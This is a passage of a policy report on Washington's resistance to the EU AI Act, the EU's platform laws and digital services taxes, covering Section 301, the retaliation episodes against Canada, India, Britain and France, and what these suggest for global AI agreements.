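# American Objections to Foreign Regulation of US AI Firms, and What They Suggest About Resistance to Global AI Rules

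## Which foreign rules reach American AI firms, and how can Washington retaliate?

Since 2025 the United States government has contested foreign laws that tax or regulate American technology companies, mainly the digital services taxes of several countries, two European Union laws on online platforms, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The companies affected include developers of the most capable AI systems, such as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. American officials have responded with threats of tariffs, proposals to tax foreign investors, and bans on travel to the United States.

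A separate debate concerns limits on AI that the United States would agree to with other states. Whether Americans would resist such an agreement as they resist existing foreign laws depends on what they object to in those laws, and so on what the laws require.

### How a law in Brussels binds a company in California

A Californian company must meet EU conditions when it offers a covered product or service to people in the EU, much as a Japanese carmaker must meet American safety standards to sell cars in Ohio. The EU has no general authority over the company itself. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that the AI Act likewise covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever its headquarters, and that a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A company that dislikes the terms can stay out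 of the EU, but it would give up a market of about 450 million people.

The effect is stronger for AI than for cars because a developer usually trains one large model and sells it worldwide. A European duty to document or test that model therefore governs work done in California.

Large potential fines give companies another reason to comply. EU law caps fines at a percentage of a company's worldwide revenue. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of $403 billion last year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026), so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion under the AI Act, $24 billion under the Digital Services Act and $40 billion under the Digital Markets Act. Actual fines have been far smaller. The roughly $1 billion that the EU fined Google in July 2026 was about a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's revenue.

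### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates most AI according to its use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information about the models to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material.

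Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days. A provider whose model passes it must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must test the model (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

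The Act's duties for general-purpose models matter most to American developers of large models. They began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand to evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a provider just for blocking an evaluation or refusing a request for information. Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026) note in a legal bulletin that the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other systems. They add that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed certain rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

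The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online content. Platforms must let users report illegal material, explain decisions to remove posts and disclose who pays for advertisements. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, such as those to elections or children, and undergo outside audits. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. The DSA affects AI developers mostly when they also run a social network or a search engine.

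The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for "gatekeepers", very large platform companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets set thresholds for user numbers and for either turnover or market value. Designated gatekeepers include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company ByteDance. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of rivals, a duty central to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). It must also let app developers direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

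Individual countries, in Europe and beyond, levy digital services taxes on large digital companies' revenue from local users, typically from advertising, online marketplaces or the sale of user data. Because companies can't deduct their costs, these taxes can take a large share of profit. A 3% tax on revenue takes 30% of the profit of a business with a 10% margin, and a business making a loss still pays. Many countries enacted the taxes while negotiating a plan to give countries where consumers live more right to tax multinationals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes*, a briefing for Congress. That plan is unlikely to take effect without American agreement. Digital services taxes affect Google, Meta and Amazon, which finance their AI work largely from other businesses, but mostly don't apply to AI labs that earn their revenue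 from model subscriptions.

### Section 301

American officials have several ways to respond, and they most often invoke Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which leads trade negotiations, act against foreign practices it finds unfair to American commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* is the source for the procedure described below.

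1. Initiation. USTR opens a case on its own account or on a petition, which it must accept or reject within 45 days. It publishes a notice and asks the foreign government for consultations.
2. Comment and hearing. Companies and other interested parties submit written views and may testify before a committee of officials from several agencies.
3. Determination. USTR decides whether the practice meets the legal test, normally within 12 months if no trade agreement is at issue. If the practice is "unjustifiable" and burdens American commerce, or breaks a trade agreement, USTR must act. If it is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, USTR may act.
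4. Action. After a further round of comments, USTR can impose tariffs, suspend trade concessions or accept a binding agreement in which the other government ends the practice or pays compensation. Measures lapse after four years unless someone asks for their continuation and USTR reviews the case.

The test suits digital disputes for two reasons. "Commerce" includes services and investment, so the complaint need not concern goods. And the test covers "unreasonable" laws as well as discriminatory ones, so USTR can act against a law that treats American and European companies alike.

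The statute also permits fees or restrictions on the other country's services. A fee could hit European software or consulting firms that compete with American ones, whereas a tariff on European wine punishes people with no connection to platform law. In December 2025 USTR threatened action against European companies, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. By November 2026 it had not opened the Section 301 case it would need to impose fees on services.

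### The Supreme Court ruling and the turn to Section 301

Until February 2026, President Donald Trump had a faster way to impose tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency, and in 2025 Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from almost every trading partner, with no investigation or hearing beforehand. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorize tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the Court reasoned that "regulate" does not ordinarily mean "tax", and that the government could not name a statute in which it does. The Court also reasoned that the other powers in the same clause, such as blocking or prohibiting transactions, serve to sanction and control, and that none raises revenue.

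After the ruling, Trump first imposed a 10% surcharge under Section 122 of the 1974 act, which limits such surcharges to 15% and 150 days. The ruling did not affect Section 301, and on the day it was issued Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative, promised Section 301 investigations of most major trading partners. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on Supreme Court IEEPA Decision* (2026) listed digital services taxes and discrimination against American technology companies among the subjects.

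USTR then moved quickly, though mostly on other subjects. In March it opened a case against 60 economies over goods made with forced labor, and in July, as the surcharge expired, it imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5%. USTR (2026) announced a second case, over excess factory capacity in 16 economies, on 11 March. Written comments closed on 15 April, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026), and hearings ran from 5 to 8 May. In November USTR found against 14 of the 16 and proposed a 15% duty on many EU goods, as EUalive's *U.S. proposes new Section 301 tariffs on EU and 13 other partners* reports. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) gives 5 January 2027 as the deadline for comments on the proposal.

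Only the case against Brazil, which USTR opened in July 2025, has dealt with digital rules. It covered digital trade and electronic payments alongside ethanol and other matters, and ended a year later in a 25% tariff. No comparable case exists against the EU, despite pressure for one. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, sets out what an investigation of the DMA might contain. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers urged him to open one into both platform laws. On 24 July Trump declared on social media that an investigation would begin at once, but a presidential post does not start the legal procedure. The Congressional Research Service's list of cases, updated on 2 November, does not include one against the EU, and USTR had announced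 none by 19 November.

So the ruling slowed retaliation. Even the forced-labor case, on an accelerated timetable, took more than four months, and a tariff threat now needs documented evidence behind it. But the president can still act abruptly. In July 2026 Trump used Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which addresses discrimination against American commerce, to order 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of annual imports from Canada. No president had invoked it before, according to White & Case's *Trump administration imposes 50% tariffs on certain Canadian products* (2026). The more immediate restraint on retaliation against the EU may be political. The European Parliament attached a clause to the 2025 trade deal under which, EUalive reports, American rates above 15% would void the agreement.

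### Taxes on investors and bans on travel

Congress has also considered raising taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it regards as unfair. A provision known as Section 899, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, would have added 5 percentage points to the tax on their American income, rising by 5 points a year to a maximum of 20. Digital services taxes were among the triggers. Congress dropped the provision that summer after the G7, a group of large advanced economies, reached an understanding on a different tax, the global minimum tax on multinationals. According to the official estimate cited in a Congressional Research Service briefing, Section 899 would have raised $116 billion over ten years but lost revenue towards the end of that period. The Congressional Research Service also warned that foreigners might invest less in the United States.

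Washington can also use an older law. Section 891 of the tax code, *Doubling of rates of tax on citizens and corporations*, doubles US tax rates for the citizens and companies of any country that the president finds to impose "discriminatory or extraterritorial taxes" on Americans. The total tax may not exceed 80% of taxable income, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *What Is the Revenge Tax*. No president has ever applied the law, but Trump has asked officials to examine its use.

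Visa restrictions target individuals. The Secretary of State can refuse entry to foreigners whose presence might seriously harm American foreign policy. In December 2025 the State Department used this power against five Europeans whom it accused of promoting censorship, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner closely associated with the DSA.

Sections 891 and 899 respond to taxes, so Washington could not use them against the AI Act. It would have to rely mainly on Section 301 and visa bans, or on Section 338 if it could show discrimination, to retaliate against a law on AI safety.

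### Compute caps, licensing and the question of who makes the rule

Compute caps and licensing are the limits that come up most in discussions of a global agreement on AI. A compute cap is an agreed maximum, which can limit the FLOP used to train a system, the computing power used to run one, or the number of chips held in one place. Licensing requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models.

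The EU's AI Act does not cap the computing power used to train general-purpose models or require developers to get a license. A company may exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by any amount if it accepts extra duties. It must notify the Commission of such a model but does not have to wait for approval. A cap or a licensing system could therefore restrict American developers more than the AI Act, which Washington already opposes.

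International rules would also differ in origin. The AI Act, the platform laws and the digital taxes are foreign rules, made by other jurisdictions without the United States, and they bind American companies only because those companies do business there. An international rule would be agreed between states and would bind the United States as a party. American negotiators would help write it, American authorities would probably enforce it at home, and it could bind Chinese developers on the same terms if China joined. A company could not escape it by leaving a market. Washington would not need tariffs to resist it, since it could decline to join.

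The distinction between an international agreement and a foreign rule is not always clear. The global minimum tax came out of a framework of 141 countries, but the United States adopted no part of it. Some members still passed laws allowing them to tax the profits that American companies earn at home, which some in Washington saw as a breach of sovereignty. In January 2026 the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that oversees the plan, announced an exemption for American multinationals. An AI agreement without the United States could follow the same course if its members applied the limits to every company selling in their markets. Washington would then see it as a foreign rule, no matter how many governments had signed it.

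## Why does Washington fight digital services taxes, and have its threats worked?

Washington was fighting digital services taxes before the EU had adopted its platform laws or the AI Act. The dispute began in 2019, when France put a 3% tax on what large companies earn there from targeted advertising and from running online marketplaces. Other countries followed, and by June 2026 roughly half of the OECD's European members had adopted, announced or proposed such a tax, according to a Tax Foundation count in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. Canada and India dropped their taxes when faced with American pressure or the prospect of it, while France and Britain have kept theirs.

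### The American complaint and the European reply

American officials' first objection is that digital services taxes fall mostly on American companies. The French tax applies to groups with at least €750 million in worldwide revenue from the taxed services and €25 million in France. The French government initially expected about thirty groups to qualify, most of them American. The tax does not cover online retailers that sell their own goods, many of which are European. French journalists call it the "taxe GAFAM", after Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. In December 2019 USTR found the tax "unreasonable and discriminatory", a finding quoted in the title of Thompson Hine's *USTR Section 301 Investigation Report*. USTR also objected that France had applied the tax retroactively, and to revenue instead of profit.

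Washington's other complaint is that the United States should have the main right to tax the profits of a company that develops its products in California. American companies generally can't credit a digital services tax against their US tax bill, so they may pay both taxes on the same income.

European governments answer that the existing system taxes these companies too little. A country can normally tax a company's income only if the company has a taxable presence there, and an advertising platform can serve millions of people from an office elsewhere. The large American firms record vast sales in Europe but little taxable profit there, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026). Olof Gill, a spokesman for the European Commission, called the taxes "non-discriminatory" and said they apply to all large companies wherever they are from, as quoted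 in BNN Bloomberg's *Trump threatens 100% tariff penalty on countries that impose tax* (2026).

Governments that levy the taxes also point out that nobody has agreed on a replacement. Even ITIF (2026), which wants Washington to retaliate, concedes that talks on a global plan for taxing multinationals have not yet produced results. The United States, whose consent the plan needs, is partly responsible.

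The evidence that digital services taxes discriminate against American companies is mixed. France took the €750 million threshold from an international standard for tax reporting by multinationals, so it probably did not choose the number to catch Americans. The choice of services is harder to defend as neutral, because a government that taxes online advertising and marketplaces but few other profitable cross-border businesses knows that American companies will pay the most.

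### How 3% of revenue becomes 30% of profit

Suppose a company takes in €100 million from French users and spends €90 million to do so, leaving a profit of €10 million. A 25% corporate income tax would take €2.5 million. A 3% digital services tax would take €3 million, or 30% of the profit, because it applies to revenue before costs are deducted.

The company owes both taxes. If it can deduct the digital tax as a cost, its taxable profit falls to €7 million and its income tax to €1.75 million. It then pays €4.75 million in total, or 47.5% of its profit, compared with 25% without the digital tax.

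Dividing the tax rate by a company's profit margin gives the equivalent tax on its profit. A 3% tax on revenue takes 60% of profit at a 5% margin, but only 10% at a 30% margin, which is close to Alphabet's. The American argument is therefore strongest for companies with thin margins, and the best-known payers are not among them. Britain reduces the burden on low-margin companies by letting them choose another calculation, under which a loss-making business owes nothing.

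The companies also do not necessarily bear the cost. In France, Google's advertising service and sellers on Amazon have already passed it on to their customers, according to *Taxe numérique européenne à 3%* (Guyot, 2026). So French advertisers and shoppers pay part of a tax that Trump describes as money taken from American companies.

### Tariffs prepared and shelved, 2019–2021

USTR opened its Section 301 case against France in July 2019, within days of the French parliament's vote. After finding against the tax that December, it proposed tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne and cheese. In summer 2020 it settled on a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of cosmetics, soap and handbags, but delayed the start to leave time for talks. It suspended the tariffs in January 2021, the day after they were due to begin.

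In June 2020 USTR opened investigations into digital services taxes that 10 other trading partners had adopted or were considering (Fortnam, 2020, *USTR announces new investigations into digital services taxes*). In June 2021 the Biden administration's Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, announced 25% tariffs on about $2.1 billion of goods from Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey, but immediately suspended them. USTR had set the tariffs to collect roughly as much as American companies paid in digital taxes.

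A truce followed in October 2021. Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain could keep their taxes until the global plan took effect, and would then credit companies for part of what they had paid in the meantime. In return, the United States dropped its tariffs. India and Turkey soon accepted similar terms. The truce expired in June 2024 with the plan still not in force.

Importers never paid any of these tariffs, and no government repealed its tax in that period. The threats did get the taxing countries to accept that their taxes were temporary, but ending them depended on a global agreement that never came.

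### Canada and India withdraw their taxes

Trump took up the dispute again on 21 February 2025, a month after returning to office, when he signed a memorandum entitled *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*. He told USTR to consider renewing the cases against Austria, Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and to consider a new one against Canada. He also promised tariffs against any foreign tax, fine or regulation that was discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to transfer significant funds from American companies. The memorandum combined disputes over tax and regulation that earlier administrations had mostly handled separately.

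Canada's Parliament passed the newest of the digital services taxes in 2024. The 3% tax applied retroactively from 2022, so American companies faced a first bill of about $2 billion on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks over it. Two days later, Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced that the government would halt the collection and introduce legislation to repeal the tax, and the talks resumed.

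Canada was Washington's quickest success in this dispute, but it gained little in return. Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement to 35% on 1 August 2025, citing fentanyl among other grievances. The 50% tariffs under Section 338 followed in July 2026.

India's retreat was more gradual. It had taxed online advertising bought from foreign companies at 6% since 2016, and foreign e-commerce companies at 2% since 2020. It abolished the 2% levy, the subject of the earlier American case, in August 2024, before Trump's re-election. The 6% levy ended on 1 April 2025, the day before Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Indian ministers were then negotiating a trade deal with the United States and wanted to remove a source of friction. American pressure probably explains the timing of the second repeal better than the first. Repealing the levies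 did not protect India from tariffs. By the end of August 2025, most of its exports to the United States faced a 50% tariff, half of it imposed over India's purchases of Russian oil.

### Britain and France keep theirs

Britain has taxed the revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces at 2% since April 2020. In May 2025 it became the first country to reach a trade deal with the second Trump administration, with concessions on beef and ethanol but none on the tax. American officials kept complaining about the tax, and in December 2025 the administration paused a technology partnership with Britain that included cooperation on AI. Press reports listed the tax among the reasons. *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the tax was still in place when Trump issued his broadest threat in June 2026. *EU stands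 firm despite new US tariff threats* (China Daily, 2026) notes that Washington has never carried out its threats over the British tax.

Many French politicians have wanted to go further. The National Assembly voted in October 2025 to double the rate to 6%, despite the economy minister's warning of American retaliation, but the increase never became law.

USTR kept pressing Europe in the meantime. In December 2025 it threatened European service companies, naming Spotify, SAP and the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets, according to Accounting Today. In April 2026 Greer told a House panel that eliminating digital services taxes remained a priority, according to *USTR Seeking 'Outcomes' On DSTs, Stronger USMCA Rules* (Moroses, 2026). He had some possible Section 301 actions "in draft" in case negotiations failed, according to *Digital services taxes target of draft Section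 301 actions, USTR says* (Hubacker, 2026).

### The threats of June 2026

In mid-June 2026, shortly before a G7 summit in Evian, France, Trump told the New York Post he would put a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its digital services tax. President Emmanuel Macron refused on French television, saying Europe and the United States had just concluded a tariff agreement and now needed stability, according to Xinhua's *Trump threatens 100 pct tariff on French wines, champagnes* (2026).

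On 26 June, a day after the EU gave final approval to that agreement, Trump widened the threat. He said any country imposing a digital services tax on American companies would face "a 100% TARIFF on any and all Goods", regardless of its trade deal. He wrote that several European countries were close to introducing such a tax and that the tariff would follow "if they proceed", according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). He seems to have aimed this second threat mainly at new taxes, such as the one Germany began drafting at the end of 2025. The Commission promised a swift and decisive response to any such tariff.

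Trump had imposed neither tariff by early December 2026. His limited legal options partly explain why. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in February, he has had no quick way to impose a 100% tariff. Section 338 caps tariffs at 50%, and a new Section 301 case would take months, though he could revive a dormant one on European digital taxes from his first term, according to TTNews' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. He had not publicly done so.

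France kept its tax at 3%. In October the finance committee of the National Assembly backed an increase to 15%, against the advice of the deputy responsible for the budget. The increase would have raised annual revenue from about €890 million to nearly €4 billion, according to *La taxe GAFAM pourrait passer de 3 % à 15 %* (Erculisse, 2026). At that rate, a company with a 10% profit margin would have owed one and a half times its profit. The full Assembly rejected the increase later that month, according to *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés* (Musset, 2026). The American threat may have swayed some deputies, but a fivefold increase would have met resistance even without it.

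Deputies then passed another levy, of 5.5 cents on each gigabyte of data sent to French internet users. The vote was 11 to 10, with the government opposed, and the measure still had to pass through the rest of the budget process, according to *France : l'Assemblée nationale adopte un amendement de taxe*. The levy is meant to apply to companies including Netflix, Google and Meta, RTL's *Taxe sur Internet* (2026) reports. So the June threats had not deterred French politicians from pursuing such taxes.

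By late November the EU itself was also considering a new 3% levy on some revenues of large technology companies to help finance its next budget. Guyot reports that Washington objected and that Ireland might block it. EU tax measures generally need the consent of all member states, and Ireland hosts the European headquarters of Google, Meta and Apple. Earlier plans for an EU-wide tax failed because countries like Ireland opposed them, so if this one fails too, Trump's threat may have had little to do with it.

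### Why some governments gave way

| Government | Tax | Goods exports sent to the US (rough share, 2024) | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3%, first payment due June 2025 | Three quarters | Dropped two days after Trump broke off talks |
| India | 6% on online advertising from 2016, 2% on e-commerce from 2020 | Just under a fifth | Abolished in 2024 and 2025 |
| Britain | 2% from 2020 | A sixth | No repeal, despite threats since 2020 |
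| France | 3% from 2019 | A twelfth | Kept at 3% |

Trade dependence explains Canada's choice best. Canada relies on the American market by far the most of the four, and a breakdown in trade talks would have put far more at risk than the tax would have raised. Trade dependence also explains France's position fairly well. The United States takes 21% of French wine and spirits exports, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on French wines over digital tax* (2026), so winemakers have good reason to worry, but they are a small part of the French economy. Trade dependence doesn't explain why India and Britain chose differently from each other, since they depend on the American market to a similar degree.

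Economic size does not explain which countries held out, either. India's economy is about as large as Britain's and larger than Canada's. The EU conducts trade policy for all its members and could retaliate on France's behalf, but Britain held out despite being outside the EU.

Timing fits more of the cases. Canada had not yet collected any of its tax, so withdrawing it did not reduce existing revenue, and Canada badly wanted to finish negotiations that were under way. New Zealand abandoned a digital tax bill in May 2025, before the tax had begun. India was also negotiating, though it gave up a levy it had collected for nine years. Britain and France had taxes that already raised hundreds of millions a year. By the time of the June 2026 threats, both had also concluded trade deals that left those taxes in place, so giving way would have meant making further concessions for terms they thought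 they had already secured.

Trump's legal position changed over the same period, which makes the cases harder to compare. In June 2025 he could raise tariffs on Canada within days, but a year later he could not do the same to France. Other governments had also seen Canada and India face higher tariffs after giving way. There are too few cases to be confident in any single explanation, but American threats seem to have done more to stop new or planned taxes than to remove established ones.

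### The objections behind the dispute

Washington's main objections are that foreign governments use taxes and fines to take money from American firms, and that the rules fall mostly on those firms. Trump made both in August 2025, when he wrote that digital taxes and regulations were designed to harm or discriminate against American technology and that the United States was no longer the world's "piggy bank".

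In 2021 the Biden administration accepted the outline of a plan that would have let other countries tax more of the profits of large American companies, provided that the plan covered the biggest multinationals in nearly every industry. The administration was willing to lose some revenue to end the discrimination against American companies. Trump rejected the plan when he returned to office, which suggests that a broader tax would not have satisfied him.

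The claim that other governments are taking America's tax base is also a form of the jurisdiction objection. It concerns which government has the right to the money. It has little to do with foreign officials deciding how an American company may build or run its products, since a digital services tax doesn't regulate either.

The innovation objection is weak against digital services taxes. A company can pay the tax without changing a product or delaying a model, so the only plausible harm is that it has less to invest. Companies together owe about $1 billion a year under the French tax, roughly a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's revenue alone. Trump has also raised the rivalry objection, claiming that digital taxes and regulations "give a complete pass" to China's largest technology companies, as quoted by ITIF. The French tax's thresholds do not exempt Chinese companies, and the French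 government expected some Chinese groups to pay.

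## Do the EU's platform laws single out American companies?

Unlike digital services taxes, the EU's two platform laws govern how companies run their products. American officials' main complaint about the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with online content, is that it leads to the suppression of speech that is lawful in the United States. Their main complaint about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law, is that it falls almost entirely on American companies. Evidence for one complaint does little to support the other, because a law can restrict speech without discriminating against American companies, and vice versa.

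### The speech objection to the Digital Services Act

Content is illegal under the DSA only if it breaks another EU law or the law of a member state. Some of those laws ban speech that the US Constitution protects. Germany and France, for example, punish Holocaust denial. A platform that learns of illegal content has to act on it or risk liability.

The most detailed American case comes from the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee, which subpoenaed technology companies for their communications with foreign regulators. In *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, published in July 2025, the staff argued that large platforms usually apply one set of content rules worldwide, so tightening a rule to satisfy EU regulators also leads platforms to remove posts by Americans. They also criticized a May 2025 European Commission workshop, where an exercise about anti-Muslim abuse treated the comment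 "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In a second report, published in February 2026, they used company documents to argue that the Commission had pressed platforms for years to restrict lawful political speech, and that TikTok had changed its worldwide rules because of the DSA.

The Trump administration took up the complaint in the summer of 2025. In early August Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed American diplomats in Europe to lobby to have the DSA repealed or amended. According to Reuters, which saw the cable, the changes he wanted included a narrower definition of illegal content and lower fines. Later that month Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, wrote to more than a dozen companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. He warned that they could break American law if they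 censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy a foreign government. A company could satisfy both Ferguson and the EU by applying European rules only to European users, but it would have to run two policies.

Some executives had already made the complaint. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Europe had a growing number of laws "institutionalizing censorship" and that Meta would work with Trump to resist such pressure.

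The Commission replies that the DSA addresses content that is illegal in Europe, does not require platforms to remove lawful content, and does not govern what Americans read in the United States. It adds that platforms make the great majority of their moderation decisions under their own terms of service. The DSA also gives users some protection against censorship by the platforms, since users can demand reasons for a removal and contest it.

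This reply is correct about the text of the law but incomplete. The largest platforms must reduce risks to elections and "civic discourse", which they can do partly by limiting posts that are misleading but lawful. The House staff also accuse the Commission of influencing the platforms' own terms of service, so the number of decisions made under those terms doesn't show that the Commission had no influence on them.

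Perhaps the best evidence for the American side is a letter from August 2024. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Elon Musk hours before Musk interviewed Trump, then a presidential candidate, on his social network X. Breton reminded Musk of X's duties under the DSA and warned about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said that Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues, and he resigned the next month in a separate dispute. X received no penalty over the interview, but a senior official had invoked the law in connection with an American candidate's speech, as critics had predicted.

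### The fine on X and the visa bans

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued the first DSA fine, €120 million (about $140 million; SiliconANGLE, 2025), against X for violations that had little to do with speech. It found that X misled users by selling blue check marks, which had once indicated a verified account, without properly checking who the buyers were. It also found that X kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data, and none of its findings concerned a post that X had failed to remove.

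Rubio nevertheless called the fine an attack on the American people. The Commission left open a separate part of the case, on illegal content and disinformation, which will test the speech objection more directly. In January 2026 it opened another investigation of X, over sexualized images of real people that users made with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company.

On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced the visa bans on Breton and four campaigners. Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford, both British, run organizations that study online hate and disinformation. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon lead HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse and has official status under the DSA to report illegal content. Breton responded that elected representatives had approved the DSA, which the European Parliament had passed in 2022 by 539 votes to 54.

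The bans could not directly affect enforcement, since Breton had left office and the other four had never enforced the DSA, but they may have been a warning to current officials. They also caused a free speech dispute in the United States, where Ahmed, a legal permanent resident, sued to prevent his deportation. A federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

### The discrimination objection to the Digital Markets Act

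The DMA's thresholds do not mention nationality. To be presumed a gatekeeper, a company must have had EU sales of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or have been worth at least €75 billion in the most recent year. It must also run a "core platform service", such as a search engine, app store or social network, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

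ITIF, a think tank whose funders include several of the gatekeepers, argues that European lawmakers first decided which American companies to regulate and then set these thresholds to include them and exclude European ones. ITIF's main evidence is a remark by Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the law through the European Parliament. He said the law should focus on the top five companies and should not include a European one just to appease the United States. Parliament's committee, working from his draft, also called for higher thresholds than the Commission had proposed.

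ITIF also objects that the thresholds measure a company's overall size instead of its market dominance. A company can be designated a gatekeeper without proof that it dominates a market, while a European company that does dominate one avoids designation if it is small overall. A designated gatekeeper also cannot defend a forbidden practice by showing that the practice helps consumers.

The count of gatekeepers supports ITIF's case more strongly than ITIF recognizes. Five of the seven are plainly American, and ITIF attributes 21 of the 23 designated services to them. ITIF counts Booking.com as European because its headquarters are in Amsterdam, but its parent company is based in Connecticut. By ownership, six of the seven gatekeepers are American, and the seventh, ByteDance, is Chinese.

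Intent is harder to establish. Schwab made his remark in a 2021 Financial Times interview, in which he also suggested the Chinese company Alibaba as a possible sixth target. He clearly had particular companies in mind and didn't want a European one added for diplomatic reasons, but that does not show that he chose them because they were American. Lawmakers who want to regulate the largest platforms will naturally check which companies a threshold would cover.

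American lawmakers made a similar choice in January 2022, when the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bipartisan bill to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products. It would have applied mainly to platforms worth more than $550 billion, and so would have covered much the same American companies as the DMA. The bill never became law, but its sponsors almost certainly did not mean to discriminate against Americans. American courts also ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 that it had illegally monopolized parts of online advertising.

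ITIF's preferred alternative has produced a similar result. Britain's digital competition law requires regulators to show that a company has "substantial and entrenched market power" before they impose special duties. ITIF notes that they have designated only Apple and Google so far. If a test of market power leads to the same companies as a test of size, the DMA's size thresholds are probably not the main reason its gatekeepers are American.

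The financial threshold also doesn't explain why the DMA leaves out two of ITIF's examples of favored European companies. SAP, the German business software company, and Spotify, the Swedish music service, were each worth far more than €75 billion in 2025. SAP mainly serves businesses and lacks a platform with the required number of users. Spotify has enough users, but the DMA's list of core platform services does not include music streaming. The choice of services therefore matters at least as much as the numerical thresholds, as it does with the French digital tax, and it spared Spotify, a large European company. Critics could examine a computing-power threshold in the same way.

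The Commission has also used its discretion in favor of American companies, which it would not have done if it were trying to designate every American service it could. It declined to designate Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing and X's social network, although each met the thresholds, because it accepted that they were not important gateways between businesses and customers. It accepted a similar argument from the South Korean company Samsung about its web browser.

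Trade law does not always require proof of intent. Section 301 treats a practice as discriminatory if it denies American services the treatment that local ones receive. Under World Trade Organization rules on services, even a law that treats all suppliers identically can be discriminatory if it favors domestic ones. The United States could therefore base its case on the DMA's effects alone. The EU would answer that a national marketplace and Google are not comparable, and the outcome would depend largely on whether a tribunal agreed.

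The burden on the companies is modest for businesses of their size. ITIF reports that Meta had spent more than 590,000 working hours on compliance by March 2024, and cites an industry estimate that compliance costs each American gatekeeper about $200 million a year. A study it cites estimates that the five companies lose $8.2 billion to $18.1 billion in revenue a year. Even the upper figure is less than 1% of their combined worldwide revenue of roughly $2 trillion.

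Some of the companies that benefit are American too. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, has long fought Apple's and Google's app store rules, which the DMA restricts. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must give competing AI assistants access to the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses. It also began specifying how Google must share search data with rivals, possibly including chatbot providers. American AI developers such as OpenAI could gain from both measures.

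### How the EU treats Chinese and European companies

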